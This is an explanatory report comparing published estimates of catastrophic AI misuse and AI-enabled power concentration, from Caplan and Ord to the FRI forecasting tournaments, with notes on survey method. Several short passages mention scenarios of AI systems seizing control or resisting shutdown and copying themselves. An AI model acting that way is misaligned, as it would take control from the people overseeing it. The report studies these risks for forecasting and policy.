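# Published estimates of catastrophic AI misuse and AI-enabled power concentration

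## What the estimates are about and how they are made

Researchers and forecasters have published numerical estimates of several ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to disaster. Two of these dangers come from people who control or use AI, rather than from AI systems that escape human control. In catastrophic misuse, somebody uses AI to do harm on an enormous scale. In extreme power concentration, AI helps a small group take or keep power that nobody else can check. The estimates differ in event, deadline and kind of answer, so readers cannot compare the numbers directly.

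### The two dangers

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for example with a pathogen, another weapon or a cyberattack. A terrorist group that wants to release a modified virus but lacks the laboratory skill to grow one could grow it with help from an AI system that guides its members past each failed step, as an experienced virologist would. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a briefing from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names bioweapons as the most concerning new destructive technology. It also treats governments as possible misusers. It describes governments and large companies as more likely than terrorists to control AI that can invent new weapons, though a terrorist group might get round a model's safeguards, steal the model, or start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

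Cyberattacks fit the category less well. 80,000 Hours considers even the costliest of them far from an extinction-level event, and worries mainly that an attack could give access to something more dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal. Whether a cyberattack belongs in an estimate therefore depends on the severity threshold, the amount of harm an event must cause to be counted. A large cyberattack could meet a threshold set in billions of dollars, but nearly all would fall short of a threshold of human extinction.

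Extreme power concentration here means a small group holding huge, unchecked power over everyone else because AI made it possible. For example, a president whose army has come to rely on autonomous weapons could make sure that they obey him and not the law. If he lost an election, he could order them to surround parliament, and they would obey even though human soldiers might have refused. Rose Hadshar discusses automated coups of this kind in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025).

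Such a coup is a power grab, a deliberate seizure of control over a government or other powerful institution. A small group could also gain extreme power without a power grab. AI might make a few companies so rich that the government depends on their taxes and starts to serve them instead of the voters. Or the people who run the AI systems that everyone consults for news and advice might keep the public from noticing what is happening. 80,000 Hours worries most about these routes in combination. It defines the end state as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future, so even a successful coup in one country may be only a step toward it.

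A pandemic kills within months or years, but much of the harm from a dictatorship comes from how long it lasts, whether it kills many people or few. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. AI could make lock-in more likely because people whose labour has lost its value gain nothing by striking, and because an AI system could keep carrying out a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a permanent world dictatorship could count as one. Estimates that cover only extinction leave out most of this danger.

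### Where they overlap

A government that uses AI to watch its citizens, censor them and pick out dissidents for arrest is both misusing AI and concentrating power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the tools for this in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). According to The Decoder, they are swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda that runs for years, and strategic AI advice. He uses the word "misuse" for both dangers, which Gizmodo quotes him as calling "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

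Survey categories for misuse and power concentration can overlap because both can include government repression. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which surveyed AI systems rather than people, includes propaganda, censorship and surveillance in its answer option for malicious use, along with engineered pathogens. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also puts surveillance under misuse but has a separate category for power centralisation. A respondent who fears an AI-run police state could therefore raise the figure for misuse, the figure for power concentration, or both, and adding the two figures might count the same risk twice.

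### Why anyone compares them

Measures that reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse can increase the risk of power concentration, and vice versa. 80,000 Hours argues that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had access to the most dangerous capabilities. But a handful of executives or officials might then hold capabilities that nobody else could match. Releasing the same model to everyone would spread the power but also give terrorists access to it. The two goals do not always conflict. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for insiders to tamper with one, and wide access need not increase misuse if the safeguards work. Still, whoever decides on access to a powerful model has to weigh the two risks, and estimates of their relative size would help.

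### Five forms of estimate

One kind of estimate is **a probability by a date**, such as the chance that people using AI kill more than a million people before 2050. The estimate means little without its severity threshold and its time horizon, the period within which the event must happen to count. Some questions have no time horizon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) gave each respondent one of three similar questions about human extinction or comparably severe disempowerment, and only one of the three set a time limit, which was 100 years.

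Converting an estimate from one time horizon to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the risk is *r* every year, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 10% chance over 100 years is then equivalent to about 0.1% a year, or about 0.5% over five years. Constant risk is a poor assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI, so these conversions are rough at best.

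**A conditional probability.** This is the probability of an event given that something else holds, such as rapid AI progress. A reader cannot tell from it how likely the condition is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the total risk into a branch that includes a specified catastrophe and a branch that does not, and the same arithmetic works for any condition:

P(event) = P(condition) × P(event, given the condition) + P(no condition) × P(event, given no condition)

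Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and a power grab a 10% chance if progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a power grab is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. Quoting the 10% without its condition would more than triple the forecast.

Some estimates give each cause **a share of all AI catastrophes**. The respondent assumes that AI has caused a catastrophe and divides the blame among the causes. A 40% share for misuse means a 2% risk from misuse if the respondent puts the total risk at 5%, but only 0.2% if they put the total at 0.5%. Some researchers ask only for the most likely cause, as in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and count the votes. This can exaggerate a narrow preference. If all ten members of a panel give misuse a 51% share and power concentration 49%, misuse gets all ten votes.

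**Some estimates spread probability over levels of severity.** The respondent divides 100 points among the levels; Saeri and colleagues used five, from negligible to catastrophic. The points on the top level are the respondent's probability of catastrophe, in percent. The average level is much less informative. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, an expert who divides the points 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 has an average of 3. An expert who puts 50 points on negligible and 50 on catastrophic has the same average but thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely. The survey's designers also have to decide which harms belong on the same level. Saeri and colleagues put both a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in at the top, and another team could reasonably rank them differently.

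**Some surveys ask respondents to rate or rank their concern.** Respondents choose from grades such as "a little concern" and "extreme concern", or pick the few risks that worry them most. These questions are quick to answer, but the answers are hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, acknowledge that a scenario may get a high grade because it seems likely, disastrous, or both, and that they cannot tell which from their data.

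Two estimates can be compared directly only if they have the same form and cover the same event over the same period. Conditional probabilities must also have the same condition. Some of the other forms can be converted into the probability that an event happens by a given date, but this requires extra information.

| Form of estimate | What a reader needs to turn it into a probability by a date |
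|---|---|
| Conditional probability | The probability of the condition, and of the event without it |
| Share of all AI catastrophes | The same respondents' probability of any AI catastrophe by that date |
| Spread over severity levels | The points on the top level, and the date the researchers set |
| Rating or ranking of concern | No conversion exists |

If the same people in one survey rated misuse and power concentration on the same scale, their ratings show which worries them more, but not which is more likely.

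### Medians and means

Researchers usually summarize a panel's answers with a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five people estimate the chance of catastrophic misuse by 2050 as 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, the median is 2% and the mean is 2.4%. If the last person answers 60% instead of 5%, the median is still 2%, but the mean rises to 13.4%, well above the other four answers.

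The median gives the middle of the panel's answers but does not show whether a minority is much more alarmed. That minority's high estimates raise the mean, but so can one careless answer, so neither number is the correct one. If one study reports a mean and another a median, the two panels can appear to disagree even when their answers were identical.

The medians for separate dangers also can't be added to get the median for the total. For example, three panellists who treat the dangers as mutually exclusive might put misuse at 0%, 0% and 9%, and power concentration at 9%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Both medians are zero, but two of the three panellists see a 9% chance that one or the other happens, so the median for the total is 9%.

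### Where the answers come from

In an expert survey, researchers question many people who know the field, usually once and without discussion among the respondents. To keep the survey short, they may give each question to only some respondents, as Grace and colleagues did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias in their own work.

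A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously over several rounds, letting them see one another's answers and reasons and revise their own. Anonymity reduces the influence of status, and repeated rounds can resolve disagreements that arose only because experts read a definition differently, though other disagreements remain after the last round.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for a list of questions, and the organisers score their accuracy once the outcomes are known. Some organisers recruit superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions. That record is weaker evidence of accuracy on events decades away, because nobody has yet had the chance to build a record on forecasts that long.

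Forecasts can be scored only if they have resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether an event has happened. For misuse, the criteria might require that an attack cause a million deaths within a year and that an official inquiry find the attackers relied on AI. Criteria for extreme power concentration are harder to write. They would have to specify how small the group must be and how unchecked its power must be, and name a judge the group does not control.

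## Estimates published up to 2021

### A thousand years of dictatorship

In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. The estimate appears in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He repeated the figure that year in a post for the economics website Econlib, where he conceded that it involved guesswork.

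Caplan's argument starts from how briefly the worst regimes lasted. Hitler's Reich fell in less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan asked whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or had ended early by accident. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he answered that foreign armies had defeated some of them, and that new leaders had relaxed others after the old dictator was gone, partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. Better surveillance would help it find dissidents, and longer lives for its leaders would delay the problem of succession.

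Caplan's probability rises if countries merge into a single state, and he warns that fear of other catastrophes might persuade them to merge. It also depends on who controls new technology. In another Econlib post, he argues that genetic engineering would prop up totalitarianism if governments controlled it, but would be a great opportunity if parents did.

Caplan's 5% estimate covers world dictatorships of any origin, with or without AI, so it is not an estimate of AI-enabled power concentration. It excludes dictatorships that rule only part of the world or last less than a thousand years. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower than 5%, because it thinks most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. Caplan did not require the regime to be perpetual, so part of this disagreement is about which event is being estimated rather than how likely it is.

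His thousand-year horizon also makes the figure hard to compare with later ones, most of which cover a century or less. If the risk were the same in every century, 5% over ten centuries would be about 0.5% per century. By Caplan's own reasoning, though, the risk is probably uneven, because it depends on technologies that may arrive within a few decades of one another. If they all arrive this century, most of the 5% could fall within it. Caplan was not alarmed, and wrote in 2008 that anyone whom the chapter made fearful for their own future was taking him too seriously.

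### Counting deaths

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire that participants filled in at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. For each kind of disaster, participants gave their best guess of the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100.

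| Deaths before 2100 from | At least 1 million | At least 1 billion | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

By participants' median estimates, an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as superintelligent AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to cause human extinction. The median for AI was the same at a billion deaths as at extinction, which suggests that participants expected an AI able to kill a billion people to kill everyone else as well.

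None of these rows isolates the misuse of AI. The pandemic question covered engineered pathogens regardless of whether AI helped design them or whether their release was deliberate. The AI question did not distinguish AI acting on its own from AI following its owner's orders. Dictatorship had no row, and because the survey counted deaths, it could not have recorded a regime that did not kill its subjects. Several participants wrote in "totalitarian world government" when the organisers invited them to add risks, but the organisers did not ask them to estimate its probability.

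Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also named several biases that could have affected the guesses, including the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many answered.

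For years afterwards, researchers were more willing to estimate the risks from pathogens and AI than those from bad government. Michael Aird's database of published existential risk estimates (Aird 2020) includes a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong on twelve risks to civilisation. They estimated a 0 to 10% chance that AI would end human life or cause a permanent collapse within a century. They also listed "future bad global governance", but believed that nobody could quantify its chance of leading to such an outcome.

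### Dictatorship in Ord's table

The philosopher Toby Ord published a much fuller set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" as existential catastrophes. The table below gives his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from various sources within the next hundred years, as Aird's database records them.

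| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord's table has no separate row for an AI-enabled dictatorship, which fits best under "other human-made risks". That row includes dystopian scenarios, as Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), as well as nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord's chapter on future risks describes an "enforced dystopia", in which a totalitarian state gains control of the whole world against people's wishes. He thought advances in AI were especially relevant because they could allow detailed,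 automated monitoring of everything that happens in public, in the streets or online. He also mentioned that encrypted messages and other tools help rebels, and left open whether technology would help them or the state more.

If Ord counted the whole risk of dictatorship in this row, his estimate for it was below 1 in 50, because the row also covers four other dangers. He did not say how he divided the total among the five.

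Some of the risk could instead be in the 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, a term that usually means AI whose goals differ from what people want. Aird notes that Ord never says exactly what this estimate covers. It might include an AI system that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry owner. Ord mentions "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" as a further threat besides the one he finds most plausible, an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes such misuse.

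The way he arrived at the 1 in 10 suggests that dictatorship contributed little. Ord explained the figure in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, which Aird's database quotes. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future:

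0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% was in line with what typical AI experts and the public said in surveys. The 20% was Ord's judgement. Researchers trying to align AI with human values found the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so he saw little reason to put the chance of success above 80%. Both steps are about people losing control to the AI itself, not about an AI-enabled dictatorship, in which a few people would still have control.

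Ord split his estimate for nuclear war in the same way, into a 5% chance of a full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. Aird's database has no such breakdown for engineered pandemics or for other human-made risks, the two categories closest to the subject of this report.

Ord's test for a dictatorship also differs from Caplan's. Ord counts a regime as an existential catastrophe only if it cuts off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, regardless of how long it lasts. If those chances remain after a dictatorship ends, he calls it a dark age. A world government that tyrannised everyone for 1,200 years and then gave way to a flourishing civilisation would therefore meet Caplan's test but not Ord's.

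### How firm Ord's numbers are

Ord meant his estimates to show only the right order of magnitude, and warned that each could easily be three times higher or lower. That would put the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%, and the risk from other human-made causes between about 0.7% and 6%. These ranges overlap too much for the table to show which risk is greater, and how much of either risk involves AI is a further uncertainty. Aird thought that even a factor of three implied too much confidence for most of these risks.

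Other researchers have disagreed with Ord by much more. Aird's database records James Fodor's reply to Ord's book, in which Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century, 200 times lower than Ord did. He put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Extinction is a narrower event, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Fodor asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously and said he gave them mainly to show how much he disagreed. His AI figure covers a single pathway and leaves out misuse.

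The database has one earlier estimate restricted to deliberate attacks. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the annual probability of an existential catastrophe from biowarfare or bioterrorism at about 0.00019%. At a constant rate, that is about 0.02% over a century, less than a hundredth of Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics. Part of the difference may come from accidents, which Ord's figure could include, and part from growth in the risk as biotechnology improves.

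Where the estimates agree, that may be only weak evidence that they are right. Aird notes that many of the estimators had probably read one another's numbers or talked to one another, so their answers are not independent.

### Dividing up an AI catastrophe

Earlier surveys of AI experts had asked how likely a very bad outcome was, but not what would cause it. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked about causes in August 2020 and published a summary in June 2021. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, invited 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then give the probability of each of these scenarios:

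- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI.** People accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
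- **War.** Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse.** One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.
- **Other scenarios.**

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because some respondents put most of their probability on a single scenario. The respondents were specialists in AI safety, and the median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems take control of the future, leaving about half of the risk to the remaining scenarios.

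The medians were nearly equal, but respondents disagreed strongly. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the six options. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Carlier and colleagues calculated that this average would be about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

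Respondents' answers also differed by job. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the survey's results, reports that people in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. The figures were roughly 15% against 10%. Misuse could therefore have ranked first or last in a survey with a different mix of these groups.

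### Whether a dictatorship counts as misuse

Carlier and colleagues defined the misuse scenario as "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors causes an existential catastrophe", and excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI. They did not mention dictatorship, but a permanent dictatorship that somebody deliberately built with AI belongs under misuse. A government or a company is an actor, and a ruler who uses AI to crush dissent is misusing it intentionally. The survey did not limit existential catastrophe to extinction, so a regime that permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential would also qualify.

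Other writers used the word "misuse" in the same way. The Astral Codex Ten post describes the survey's misuse scenario with three examples: terrorists with new superweapons, a dictatorship that entrenches itself forever by monitoring its people, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a funder's overview of the field, lists AI as "a tool for social control" among its examples of risk. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, includes a category for totalitarianism, in which AI helps a bad value system gain absolute control over most or all of humanity.

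Some routes to extreme power concentration would fall outside the misuse scenario. If a country won a war that AI had brought about and then ruled the world permanently, the catastrophe would probably count as war. If wealth and influence drifted to a few companies without anyone planning it, the outcome would most naturally fall under "other", since there would be no intentional misuse. A dictatorship from which humanity later recovered would not count under any scenario, however many people it killed, because respondents were dividing only existential catastrophes among the scenarios. Since the misuse description did not mention dictatorship, a respondent who associated misuse with terrorism could have put even a deliberate power grab under "other".

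The misuse figure therefore covers both catastrophic misuse, such as a pandemic started by a terrorist, and extreme power concentration, such as a permanent police state. Most answers about either one went into the same option, so the figure can't show which the respondents thought was the greater danger.

### Objections to the definition of an AI catastrophe

The survey defined an existential catastrophe due to AI unusually broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if somebody had built it in time, even though the problem there is a lack of AI. One of the survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer in the instructions. A respondent recalled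 being unsure whether to count them.

Another reader objected that the definition combines catastrophes caused by too much AI with those caused by too little, which call for opposite remedies. The organisers answered that different decisions about AI could have prevented both, and that they wanted to know what respondents thought would go wrong, not what to do about it. That is a fair defence of the survey's purpose, but the definition still makes the estimates harder to interpret. Suppose terrorists release a pathogen they designed without AI, and a better AI system could have produced a vaccine in time. The attack fits the definition of an AI catastrophe even though nobody misused AI. A respondent who took the definition literally would have had to put it under "other", which would have lowered the share left for misuse.

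The organisers guessed that few respondents had thought about such cases, but could not be sure. They also acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive, and told readers to treat the results as indications of which scenarios people find plausible.

### From a share to a probability

For a single respondent, the share for misuse times the overall probability of an AI existential catastrophe gives the probability of a catastrophe from misuse. It is tempting to do the same with the medians of the whole panel. Carlier and colleagues also asked for the overall probability, and the Astral Codex Ten post gives the median answer as about 10%. Multiplying this by the median share for misuse, which was somewhere between 10% and 12.5%, gives about 1%. But the respondent with the median overall probability need not be the one with the median share, and people who are very worried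 about AI may divide the blame differently from people who are not. Three imaginary respondents show how far off the result can be:

| Respondent | Chance of an AI existential catastrophe | Share for misuse | Chance of one from misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |

The two medians multiply to 1%, twice the panel's actual median of 0.5%. With other answers, the product can be too low. Multiplying means can also give the wrong result unless the overall probability and the share are unrelated across respondents. In the example, the means are 17% and about 18%, which multiply to about 3%, while the actual mean is 1.6%.

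The survey's medians give a probability of about 1% for misuse, while its means give about 4% (a 23% overall probability multiplied by a 15% to 18% share). Individual overall probabilities ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so a few very worried respondents could have greatly raised the higher figure. The form may have lowered answers, because it offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

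Neither product has a time limit, because respondents assigned shares to the scenarios for a catastrophe that could happen at any time, and the overall median of 10% had no time limit either. The overall median for the next fifty years was about 5%, but multiplying that by the same shares would assume that every scenario is equally likely to happen early. Misuse might well happen sooner than a takeover by superintelligent AI, because people can do great harm with systems that are not yet able to act against them. If so, misuse would account for a larger share of catastrophes before 2070 than the survey's figure.

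## Forecasting tournaments since 2022 and the catastrophes they counted

Most of the estimates up to 2021 came from single authors or one-time questionnaires. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts spent months on their estimates, argued with one another and competed for prizes. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main topics, but not dictatorship.

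### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts don't reflect anything AI has done since.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made individual forecasts and explained them in writing. FRI later put them into teams, where they compared numbers, tried to persuade one another and wrote up the best arguments for high and low forecasts. The medians for the main questions come from the last stage, after this discussion.

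Accuracy is hard to reward when nobody will know the answer until 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. FRI also gave prizes for good written reasons. Reciprocal scoring rewards people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers, and they may or may not be good at predicting the future.

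FRI counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. Covid-19, by comparison, killed well under 1%. FRI defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000.

### The forecasts for AI and engineered pathogens

Hadshar reported the AI results with FRI and later wrote 80,000 Hours' briefing on extreme power concentration. Williams reported the pathogen results. The table shows median probabilities by 2100. The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists, and those in the other rows are specialists in biological risk.

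| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |

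Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was almost three times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen. Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey considered the engineered pathogen more likely at a similar threshold. Like the superforecasters' estimates, the expert medians were higher for AI, but different experts estimated the two risks. Williams notes, however, that every group in the tournament considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe.

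As in the 2008 survey, none of the rows isolates misuse. FRI did not ask whether anyone had used AI to make the pathogen, or whether anyone had directed the AI that caused the deaths. A pandemic that terrorists caused with AI's help could fit the AI rows, the pathogen rows or both. In their written arguments, some teams worried about AI that fights to avoid being shut down, and one worried that armed forces would use AI in strategic planning without understanding it and start a nuclear war.

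The pathogen figures at the 10% threshold also rest on much less work than the AI figures. FRI's funders worried that discussing how to kill so many people would produce ideas useful to an attacker. FRI therefore asked about pathogen catastrophe and extinction only in surveys before and after the main tournament, where participants gave numbers without reasons. Only 73 superforecasters and 7 of the 14 biorisk experts completed the second survey, so the experts' 3% is the median of seven answers. Williams adds that FRI recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they probably worry more than other people in biosecurity.

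Participants discussed a less severe event, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate for it was five times their median estimate for a pathogen that kills more than 10%.

The biorisk experts expected the yearly risk to be highest between 2030 and 2050. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reprints the forecasts for earlier dates and converts them into yearly rates. The biorisk experts' median for the 1% threshold was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That works out at 0.18% a year until 2030, 0.35% a year from then until 2050, and 0.05% a year for the rest of the century. If the 10.25% were spread evenly over the whole period, it would come to about 0.14% a year, less than half the rate for 2030 to 2050.

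### Forecasts of deliberate attacks

FRI's closest questions to misuse were some optional ones on biological weapons, though these did not mention AI either. Participants estimated how many attacks there would be by 2050. For attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, the experts' medians were 2 by terrorists or other non-state groups and 1.4 by states, and the superforecasters' median was 1 for each. For attacks that kill more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero for each, and the superforecasters' medians were 0.038 by non-state groups and 0.15 by states.

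The zeros are hard to reconcile with the same experts' estimate of an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2050. Laboratory accidents could explain part of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular scenarios, or that they were thinking of other scenarios, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. Participants could also skip the questions about attacks, so the medians may come from different subsets of a very small group.

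Many participants doubted that anyone would want a contagious disease as a weapon, because an attacker cannot aim it and bombs and bullets are easier to get and use. Others answered that a state without nuclear weapons might want such a disease as a deterrent, and that a group that wants to kill everybody would not need to aim it. Most teams expected technology to increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one lethal and contagious enough.

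### Disagreement after months of debate

Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the total risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The gap was widest for AI. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general.

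Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, as people may do when events won't soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

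There is some reason to favour the lower estimates, because participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also warns that superforecasters scored well mainly because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

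Accuracy on questions with known answers would be better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-range forecasts, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their beliefs about existential risk. So far, the participants' track record in the tournament gives no reason to favor either the worried or the unworried forecasters.

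The expert sample is another problem. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some participants later complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

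The smallest probabilities may depend heavily on how FRI asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples of unlikely events. An FRI employee expected a weaker effect in the tournament, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could change a figure like the superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from an engineered pathogen by a factor of ten.

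### The sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, FRI followed up with a smaller project that covered only AI. It brought together 22 participants with strongly opposed views to find out why they disagreed, a format called adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, referred by people in the effective altruism community and by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

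The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. FRI chose participants for their disagreement, so neither group's median represents the views of experts or superforecasters in general.

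Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought it would remain hard to kill everyone. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

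FRI also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

FRI counted human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes. A collapse qualified if, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stayed below one million. FRI's definition is much narrower than Ord's, which includes a dystopia that humanity can't escape.

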